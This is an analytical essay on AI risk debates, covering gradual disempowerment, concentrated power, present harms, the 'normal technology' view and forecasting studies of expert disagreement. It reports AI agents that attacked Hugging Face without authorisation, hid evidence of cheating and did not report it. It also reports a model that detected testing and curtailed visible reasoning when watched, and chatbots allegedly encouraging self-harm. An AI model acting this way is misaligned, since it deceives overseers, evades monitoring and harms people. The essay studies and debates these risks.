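Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI to pay everyone an income, the obvious remedy for falling wages, would give the government leverage over its citizens. People would rely on the government for their living when it no longer depended on them. This argument is plausible but incomplete, because retired people in many countries already live largely on state pensions, and politicians court them for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those politicians still govern countries that run on human labour. The disagreement is over whether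 votes alone would be enough to keep governments responsive, and nobody has yet seen a modern state where people have votes but little economic value.

Ownership might help more, because people who held shares in AI companies would earn money from automation instead of losing it. But Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. A family can be disempowered in relative terms even as it grows richer. If its investments grow by 5% a year while the economy grows by 20%, after 20 years the family will be about 2.7 times richer, but its share of the economy will have fallen by 93%.

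The example works only if the owners hold the wrong assets. A fund with shares in every company, including new ones, could keep pace much better than a country estate. But many people own few shares or none, and all owners rely on courts and police to enforce their claims. If the state no longer needed its citizens, their property would be safe only as long as the state chose to protect it.

Another objection is that people would notice what was happening and fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team describe plenty of feedback that worsens the problem but almost none that restrains it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have already used collective bargaining to demand rules on AI. Jedlička adds that the workers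 now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He also expects outcomes to differ between countries. The European Union's tradition of social protection might soften job losses, for example, while China's government could restrict how companies use AI.

This is the most serious difficulty for the claim that disempowerment would be global and permanent, since one large region that avoided it would refute the claim. It gives less reason to expect ordinary people to win. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was mostly short-lived. A strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs the strikers, so resistance would have to succeed early. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that countries that hold back from AI may fall behind economically, leaving the strongest economies in places where people have the least influence.

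### Can anyone test the chain?

Few observations today could prove the argument wrong. Rising wages and fast growth would fit both a good future and the early part of the decline. Kulveit and colleagues propose several measurements, including AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major business decisions that AI makes, and how much of the material that people widely read or watch is still made by humans. These would show how far AI had replaced people, but not whether people had lost influence as a result. A better test would compare governments over time. If labour's share of income fell sharply in some countries and their governments remained just as responsive to voters, the central claim would look doubtful. That evidence may take many years to collect, and by then the change could be hard to reverse.

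Estimates for this threat are as subjective as those for rogue AI. The AI researcher Andrew Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. Kulveit and colleagues, who quote him, call the risk of disempowerment "substantial" but give no number.

### Central control or dispersed power

Measures against one threat can make another worse. Suppose a government allowed only two closely guarded companies to train the most powerful models. Terrorists would find the models harder to get and inspectors would have fewer companies to watch, but a would-be dictator would need to capture only those two. If developers instead published every model, no ruler could monopolise them, but nobody could take them back from a terrorist.

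The AI industry split over open-weight models in July 2026. Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote a letter against "premature restrictions" on them, and more than two dozen companies signed it, including Meta, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic was the only major developer that had not signed by late July. The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres* presents both sides. One argument for open models is that Hugging Face needed one after OpenAI's agents broke into the company. The closed commercial tools it first tried treated its logs as possibly malicious, so it had to analyse the attack with a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers. Critics such as Anthropic reply that attackers can exploit open models more easily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

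There are options between keeping advanced AI in one guarded laboratory and letting anyone download it. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share their most advanced systems with several parties and audit them for secret loyalties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A parliament and a supreme court could then have AI as capable as the president's without its release to the public. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* proposes a publicly run AI project as a counterweight to the companies. That would reduce corporate dominance, but it would also give a powerful tool to a government that already controlled the police.

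Kasirzadeh would match the form of oversight to the risk. She wants central, international control of the most advanced AI development, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of separate bodies to watch for harms that build up across sectors. This is a sensible division of work, but others would need to be able to remove whoever ran the central authority.

Dispersing power is also a poor defence against gradual disempowerment. Competition drives companies and countries to replace people with AI, and more competitors could mean more pressure to do it quickly. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's role to fail unless countries adopt them widely, which would take international coordination and probably some authority to enforce it. So people who mainly fear a coup may want many independent AI developers, while those more worried about a slow loss of influence may want an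 agreement that binds every developer.

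## The case for harms already under way

Scammers have already stolen millions with cloned voices, and hospitals have used software that missed most of the patients it should have flagged. Nobody has yet seized a country with AI, and no AI system has taken over the world. People who rank present harms first think this difference should decide which threat ranks first. Surveys of AI researchers' worries suggest that many of them share this outlook.

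Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* adds several harms to the agreed near-term ones: junk content that pollutes the internet, the theft of intellectual property, data centres' heavy energy use and hidden harm to the people who produce training data. One of its biggest concerns is the power that society's infatuation with AI gives to the companies that sell it, so the case for present harms overlaps with the case about concentrated power.

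### Three separate claims

The case usually mixes three claims: that catastrophe is very unlikely, that nobody can estimate its probability well enough to guide policy, and that present harms deserve priority because identifiable people are suffering them now. Someone can accept any one and reject the others, and different evidence counts against each.

Jerry Kaplan thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, even though he considers AI powerful. As Mounk notes, he has argued that it may already amount to something like artificial general intelligence. His list of real existential risks includes biological warfare and possibly nuclear war, but not AI.

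Blake Richards of McGill University and three colleagues gave a fuller argument in Noema in 2023. They write that one species drives another to extinction by competing for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. AI does none of these at present. It also depends on people to mine its metals, build its chips and run its power stations, so a superintelligent system would have a reason to keep them alive. That would change only if machines did all of this work, and the four expect each major step towards such an economy to give people a chance to intervene. In Daniel Kokotajlo's scenario, however, governments don't take that chance, and instead build robots as fast as they can because they fear falling behind.

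Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they say that a well-grounded probability needs either a record of similar events, such as the accidents used to price car insurance, or a precise model, such as the one used to calculate poker odds. They argue that AI catastrophe has neither, so every estimate is a personal judgement.

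Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if it might really be zero and research could show whether it is. They compare such a risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements resolved the question. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative in this sense, but not nuclear war.

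A risk can be speculative without being unlikely. Anyone who thinks its probability is unknowable has no better grounds for calling it tiny than for calling it 10%. The right response to a speculative risk is to gather more evidence, as astronomers did when they put the asteroid's chance of impact at 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want governments to fund more research on AI risks.

Richards and his colleagues also object to calculating with such numbers because some warnings about AI resemble Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so if extinction counts as an infinite loss, even the tiniest chance of it would outrank every other problem. This is a good reply to someone who pairs a tiny probability with an unlimited loss, but it doesn't answer Evan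 Hubinger, who puts the risk above 10% and can make his case by counting only people alive today.

They also suspected that most AI researchers don't really believe in the danger, because the researchers still worked in the field and probably didn't want governments to regulate it like nuclear technology. That inference looks weaker now. More than 1,300 industry employees signed the July 2026 letter asking for a way to manage the pace of AI development worldwide, according to DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*.

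The moral claim is most convincing as a demand for redress. A woman rejected by a biased hiring program can name the company that wronged her and demand a remedy, which people who might die in a future disaster can't yet do. The claim gives companies and governments a duty to deal with present harms whatever the probability of catastrophe, but it doesn't make those harms the largest threat. It is hard to see why deaths in a future disaster would matter less because nobody knows the victims' names. A vaccination programme also saves people whom nobody can identify in advance, and few would call it a low priority for that reason. If Hubinger's ten-year forecast is right, most of the victims would also be people alive now.

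### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In an interview published by Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says "we're not AI skeptics" and calls existential threats a valid thing to worry about. He expects AI to transform society, but over decades.

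Narayanan and Kapoor begin by distinguishing capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the climate because they have better tools and more knowledge. Similarly, an AI system that can solve very hard problems doesn't control anything until it gets access to money, machines or people who will act for it. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on stopping capable systems from becoming powerful, rather than on alignment research, which tries to stop powerful systems from acting against human interests.

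They expect adoption to be slow because a new capability first has to become a product, and then people have to reorganise their work around it. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since then, but the figures illustrate the gap between trying a tool and relying on it. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of gradual testing, whereas the program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself.

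Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI at many points. A company can audit a system before using it, monitor it afterwards, give it access only to what its task requires, and install "circuit breakers" that halt it automatically when something goes wrong. These controls are a middle ground between trusting a model to behave well and having a person approve its every action. Many defences don't involve the model. For example, a model can't determine whether a persuasive email it is asked to write is for marketing or for fraud, but the victim's email provider can still filter out a fraudulent message.

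On this view, a system that followed orders so literally that it caused disasters would fail long before anyone put it in charge of something important. If an owner told a robot to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the clips, the owner would switch it off and its makers would redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor call the possibility that a system behaves well only until it has power "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Paul Christiano fears that correcting visible faults teaches systems to hide them, so whether such corrections work is one of the sharpest disagreements between the two sides.

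Their main policy is to build resilience, society's capacity to absorb a shock and recover. This includes early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, stronger cybersecurity and support for a free press. They reject nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands, because it depends on one barrier that a single leaked model could break. Most of their resilience measures would help whether or not superintelligence arrives. They concede that one group of measures, such as encouraging competition and open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

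"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is a normal technology, then discrimination, mass surveillance, inequality, job losses in particular occupations and the decline of the free press matter far more than catastrophic risks. The essay expects these harms because people and organisations will use AI to pursue their own interests, as they have used earlier technologies. Its ranking assumes that AI spreads slowly and stays under control, and it leaves out military AI.

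### How the argument changed in 2026

The 2025 essay argued that AI's risks arise mainly from its deployment rather than its development. The summer 2026 attack on Hugging Face counts against that view, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that carried it out, so slow adoption protected nobody. However, the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as close monitoring and strict limits on access, might have stopped the attack.

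Their own position had already become more specific. In May 2026 they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted that AI would change the labour market slowly but wanted extraordinary government action against its dangers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* acknowledges that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Its argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same tools. They don't expect a smooth transition and see real danger for poorly defended schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies.

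Narayanan and Kapoor oppose heavy restrictions on AI companies. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. They would rather use those months to strengthen defences, for instance by screening orders for synthetic biological material and helping hospitals find flaws in their software. But this requires agencies, legislators and local bodies to work together, which they admit the government does badly in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

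In November they launched a nonprofit, STABL, with the researcher Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the three expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They favour many defences against AI risks, of which alignment is only one, and write that resilience "must become central". They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test for it regularly. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced. Those tests covered only two case studies, so they are weak evidence about what later models will be able to do.

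Some other critics of the industry don't welcome this position. Kapoor and his co-authors criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and resist useful technology, such as self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, rejects their label in her talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). Kapoor and his co-authors oppose drastic measures, but a legal scholar points out in a Jotwell review that this opposition doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

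### Companies or "rogue" machines?

Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender give a different reason to focus on the present. In a 2023 reply to the letter seeking a pause in AI development, they and two co-authors traced AI's harms to the people and companies that deploy it, and said its builders should be accountable. If journalists write that an AI system "decided" to do something, readers may forget to ask who built it, who profited and who could have prevented the harm.

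The Hugging Face attack made this a practical question. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides important issues. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, fear that the word could help OpenAI's defence. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several states have opened inquiries. Nguyen and colleagues warn that investigators who study mainly how the models behaved may overlook how OpenAI designed the test environment and what its managers decided.

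In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Cambridge researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2025) objects to the vocabulary of superhuman AI because it obscures the part companies play in setting a system's goals and biases. He would rather discuss the Chevrolet Corvair, whose unsafe design led to changes in how manufacturers built cars. Software companies, by contrast, increasingly leave users to judge whether a product is safe enough. Heidy Khlaaf's criticism of AI in nuclear systems has a similar advantage, because it directs attention to whoever chose to install an unreliable system.

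It is unclear whether a company is legally liable for a cyberattack by its AI agent. If a human employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, the company would be liable, the law professor Gabriel Weil says in AFP's *When Rogue AI Launches A Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026). Under a negligence rule, a court would ask whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care and could have foreseen its AI agent's attack. Under strict liability, OpenAI would have to pay for the damage however careful it had been. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington thinks foreseeability will be easier to prove in later cases, now that such attacks have begun. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

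A former OpenAI safety researcher, writing in DT Next, draws a different lesson from the same attack. The agents knew that nobody had authorised their behaviour and hid evidence of cheating, and none of the 1,200 reported it. He concludes that AI is not sentient but is not "simply a tool of its wielder" either. He also blames OpenAI for failing to respond adequately to three separate alarms. These judgements are compatible, because a company can be responsible for behaviour it did not direct and still need to understand how its AI behaves.

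Gebru and Bender have a good argument about whom to hold responsible, but it is little help in judging which harm is largest. A loss of control would also result from companies' decisions, at least at first, so anyone who fears it has as much reason as Gebru and Bender do to want executives held to account.

### How large are the present harms?

Fraud has the largest figures, but the nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2025 includes many crimes that needed no AI. The link to AI can be very firm in a single case, as when an employee transfers money because a cloned voice sounded like the boss, but it is weak across the whole total. If AI were responsible for 5% of the losses, that would be about $1 billion; at 50%, it would be more than $10 billion. Unreported fraud would raise either figure.

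The alleged harms of chatbots are more serious for the people involved but harder to count. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

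These are allegations, and a court would have to consider whether the chatbot caused the harm. Saved conversations can show what the chatbot wrote, but not whether the user would have come to harm without it, because some people who confide in a chatbot are already in crisis. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same difficulty with social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms cause, whereas investigators can usually trace a transport accident to a faulty product. The claim that OpenAI misled the public may be easier to prove, since it depends on what the company knew and said.

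If the states prove that ChatGPT encouraged suicide, the finding would also be evidence against the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, and this prediction is part of their argument that people can keep AI under control. But a chatbot that talks to millions of people at any hour can do damage even if it is no better at persuasion than a skilled manipulator.

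The evidence on jobs is the least settled. The research found falling employment among young workers in exposed occupations, but Thompson pointed out in spring 2026 that American unemployment was below 5%, and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Both findings can be true. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers, 10,000 of them under 25. If the number of young workers falls by 20% while the number of older ones grows by 4%, total employment rises to 101,600 even though there are 2,000 fewer young workers. AI might not be the cause of such a decline, since high interest rates or the end of a hiring boom could also hit beginners first. The link to AI is firmer in a few occupations, such as copywriting and translation, where Narayanan and Kapoor report substantial losses.

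Some less famous harms have better evidence. A tool built by the health-software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening condition, looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One known reason is that, during development, the tool used information about whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that someone already suspected an infection. The evidence that the tool failed is firm, but the number of patients it harmed is less certain, because doctors may have caught many of the missed cases themselves.

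The harms are therefore real, but nobody has a reliable total for them, and the size of some is almost as uncertain as the probability of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this uncertainty even where it weakens the case against AI. After studying 78 election deepfakes in 2024, they concluded in an essay in *At a glance* that political misinformation is not an AI problem.

### The reply from people who fear catastrophe

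A well-documented harm is not necessarily the largest. Fraud leaves bank records and a faulty medical tool leaves patient files, but a catastrophe that has never happened leaves no records. Salvaggio wants policymakers to work out which harms are most likely, which would favour present harms almost by definition. But even a present harm certain to kill 100,000 people over the next ten years would cause fewer expected deaths than extinction, unless the chance of extinction in that time were under 1 in 80,000. Arguing that nobody can estimate that chance gives no reason to be confident that it is so low.

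Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the calculation for political as well as mathematical reasons. They think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Restrictions on fraud and discrimination don't raise this problem, because hardly anyone disputes that both are wrong. This is a serious reason for governments to act on present harms first, even if catastrophe is the larger threat. But people who would die in a catastrophe haven't consented to the risk either, and doing nothing leaves them exposed to it.

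The other part of the reply is that society can wait for evidence of harm from most products and then change the rules, as it did with cars, but waiting fails if the first conclusive evidence is the disaster itself. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports. Her figure is an impression, not a measurement. More usefully, she argues that later groups of agents could hide their tracks better and companies could play down what they find, so the world may not get another warning as clear.

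Safety tests may also be getting less informative. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's model Astra. About half the time, the model could detect that it was being tested. When the testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't judge whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor count on further research to settle whether the risk is real, and on AI to help detect deception. If models increasingly behave differently under observation, that research will take longer and its results will be harder to trust.

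Restrictions can also be a mistake, and Narayanan and Kapoor give encryption as an example. The American government once imposed export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Encryption later became the basis of online banking. But courts and officials eventually lifted those restrictions, whereas nobody could reverse an extinction. People who mainly fear concentrated power will find this less reassuring, because a government that controlled every advanced model might never give up that control.

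## Studies of why experts disagree

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people with opposing views on AI to work together for eight weeks and find out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), meaning that opponents try to state each other's views fairly, then look for evidence that would change their minds. A journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

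Half of the participants were sceptics: nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The other half were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to give figures above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some members of this more concerned group.

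The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. This narrow definition excludes both a permanent dictatorship and an AI takeover that leaves billions of people alive and the economy running.

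At the start, the median sceptic put the chance at 0.10% and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. After eight weeks, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Some of this small shift had little to do with the discussions. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4.

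Opponents in other fields also tend to keep much of their original beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement about AI. The two sides might not understand each other's arguments, might expect different events by 2030, might expect different events much later, or might have different views about how the world works in general.

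### Did the two sides understand each other?

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Sceptics read essays on AI risk, and most also questioned specialists from organisations including Google DeepMind. Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's position.

At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, and the answers mostly matched. Sceptics could explain that progress had been faster than expected, that alignment is hard and that competition makes companies careless. Concerned participants could explain that killing everyone is very difficult, that many things would have to go wrong, and that most of the case rests on theory.

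A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's views left out the first argument on that group's own list, that humanity's survival also requires many things to go right. Some misunderstanding may therefore have remained, but it is unlikely to explain why the concerned group's median was still more than 150 times the sceptics'.

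### How to score a crux

To test whether the dispute was really about the next few years, participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger dispute. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the most promising into 33 ten-minute questions and four that took about an hour each.

A good crux has an uncertain answer that would make a difference. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who gives an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will try to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her forecast to 28%. Her forecast for the other case follows from these numbers, because her present forecast has to equal the average of her two possible later ones, weighted by how likely she thinks each is:

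0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%.

If the average came to 24%, Alice would already have reason to believe 24% today. So she can't expect to become more or less worried on balance. But she can expect her forecast to move, either up by 8 points or down by 4.3, and the average size of that move is about 5.6 points.

The actual scores use a logarithmic scale, which gives changes in very small probabilities more weight than simple subtraction would. Rosenberg and colleagues then compare each score with the value of an oracle that could reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. Alice's question has about 2% of the oracle's value, which makes it one of the better questions in the study.

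An impressive event is not necessarily a useful crux. One sceptic thought it 75% likely that a robot would be able to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions by 2030, but his forecast of catastrophe would be 1.1% whether or not it could. Six questions had no value for the median person in either group, including whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release.

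The two groups also differed in what would change their views. Each would learn most from a change of mind among its own peers. After that, sceptics would learn most from progress in lethal technologies and an AI system interfering in an election on its own, and the concerned group from progress in alignment and war between major powers. Research that settled one group's main uncertainty therefore might not change the other group's view.

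### Why the best question would close so little of the gap

The question that most reduced disagreement between the groups was whether an organisation such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory.

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated its effect on all 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The pair with the median result had the aliases Blake and Yael:

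| Situation | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast during the study | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If evaluators found the abilities, both would become more worried, but Yael much more so, and the gap between them would grow. If evaluators did not, Yael would be somewhat reassured and the gap would shrink.

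Blake gave the first outcome a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into about 22%. They calculated that the gap would shrink on average from 22.7 points to about 21.5, a reduction of 1.2 points, or about 5%. Their figure comes from the logarithmic measure, whereas a plain weighted average of the gaps in the table gives a reduction of about 1 point.

Even this small reduction occurs only because Blake and Yael disagree about the odds, so each can expect the other to be surprised but not themselves. By Yael's odds, the average gap afterwards would still be 22.7 points, since Yael's present forecast already takes both answers into account. By Blake's odds, it would shrink by about 1.8 points.

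Low forecasts also limit how much anyone can expect to raise them. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The median sceptic would have moved from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found the dangerous abilities, but thought there was only a 1% chance that they would. Whatever happened by 2030, the forecast could still come true in the 70 years after that.

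These scores are averages, so an unlikely event could still change many minds. Several events together might also change more minds than any one of them, but the organisers did not ask about combinations. The answers were also not very stable. When concerned participants had ten minutes to consider two increasingly deadly AI disasters by 2030, their median forecast of existential catastrophe after such disasters was 37%. When they had an hour, it was 17%, lower than their forecast without any disasters. Such disasters might show that AI is dangerous, but they might also frighten governments into acting, and the balance between these effects is also disputed.

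### Agreement that powerful AI is coming

The two groups agreed, as outsiders might not expect, that by 2100 AI would probably outperform people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%.

The two groups disagreed about when AI would displace people as the main force that determines the future. The median answer was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. Sceptics expected slow progress in robotics and a long tail of important tasks that still needed people, as with self-driving cars. They also thought it more likely than the concerned group did that people would develop powerful AI but choose not to use it widely, perhaps because of the cost.

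The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand-year horizon. The median forecast of severe harm from AI was 30% among sceptics and 40% in the concerned group. Severe harm meant extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in typical well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The concerned group put most of the risk before 2100, giving a 35% chance for that period and 1% for 2200 to 3023, while the sceptics gave 7.6% and 20%.

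This agreement is weaker than it looks, because "severe harm" covers both human extinction and a world of miserable survivors. Nobody can check a forecast for the year 2900, either. But timing matters to anyone choosing what to work on. Someone who expects AI to stay under human control for another four centuries has good reason to put fraud or cyberattacks first today, even if they think AI could eventually do terrible damage.

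The groups also ranked possible disasters differently:

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| The population falls by more than half, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| People use AI to make life miserable for most, for example through global surveillance | 2% | 4% |
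| AI makes life miserable for most without people directing it to | 1% | 2.5% |

The concerned group thought the most likely threat was an AI system that kills everyone on purpose. The sceptics thought it was a miserable world that people deliberately create with AI, and they even rated this outcome more likely than the concerned group did.

Ranking by expected deaths changes the sceptics' answer. A 1% chance of losing at least 4 billion people means at least 40 million expected deaths, compared with about 5 million for the three kinds of extinction combined. For the concerned group, extinction caused deliberately by AI still comes first, with nearly a billion expected deaths.

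### Progress and its consequences

Experts can disagree about how fast AI will improve, or about what will happen if it does. Forecasts for fixed scenarios help separate the two. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert thought AI would have a 2% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid.

Suppose two people accept both figures, but one thinks rapid progress is 20% likely and the other 80%. Their overall forecasts are 3.6% and 8.4%. If intermediate speeds bring intermediate risks, neither forecast can fall below 2% or rise above 10%, however strongly the two disagree about speed. Now suppose both give rapid progress a 50% chance and accept the 2% for slow progress, but one puts the risk from rapid progress at 2% and the other at 40%. Their overall forecasts are 2% and 21%. A gap as wide as the one between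 Blake and Yael is therefore hard to explain unless they disagree about consequences.

Participants' forecasts of economic growth show the same pattern. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the median sceptic gave 2%. The two groups differed much less on whether powerful AI would exist by 2100, though the two questions have different end dates.

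They also disagreed about what such growth would mean for safety. Ten of the 22 would become more worried about an existential catastrophe, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their forecasts. Some thought explosive growth would be a sign that people could control very capable AI and put it to use, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

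### Different ideas of what needs explaining

Many of the arguments were only partly about AI. Sceptics usually started by observing that the world changes slowly and that detailed predictions of upheaval tend to fail. Concerned participants started by observing that the arrival of humans led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that humanity will die out after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years or that it will survive alongside something more intelligent.

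The concerned group also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought this might come from the group's position in the debate rather than their temperament, because someone who predicts a break with the past has to explain how it would happen, while a sceptic can point out that it has never happened. Another commenter replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, however hard the position is to defend, and that failing to persuade good forecasters is a bad sign.

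The reply is a reasonable warning against 99% confidence. It is weaker support for 0.1%, because the superforecasters earned their reputations mainly on political questions that resolved within two years. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over many decades.

A theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann helps to explain why eight weeks of discussion changed so little. He proved that two perfectly rational people must arrive at the same probabilities if they begin with the same priors (their beliefs before seeing any evidence) and each knows the other's resulting probabilities and rationality. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. It clearly did not hold for these participants, who also had reservations about each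 other's reasoning and exchanged arguments much more than new facts.

The study is small, and its organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap between the medians does not show how opinion divides among AI experts generally. Most of the sceptics were not AI specialists. The project also did not set out to include critics who rank discrimination or surveillance above extinction, and their disagreement with the concerned group might be quite different.

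### Tools and agents

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* covers more of the profession. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds came from academics, 16% from people in industry and 9% from AI safety researchers.

The answers formed two clusters. People who saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are exaggerated and that humans can always turn off AI that misbehaves. Those who expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation were more likely to want technical researchers to worry about catastrophe. Field calls these views "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

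The clusters are tendencies, not two separate camps. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. At least 20% must have agreed with both. The average answers by profession, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), also show where the differences are largest:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
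|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The sample included only about ten safety researchers, so their averages are rough. Even so, the three groups differ much more about whether people could switch the system off than about whether dangerous drives will emerge.

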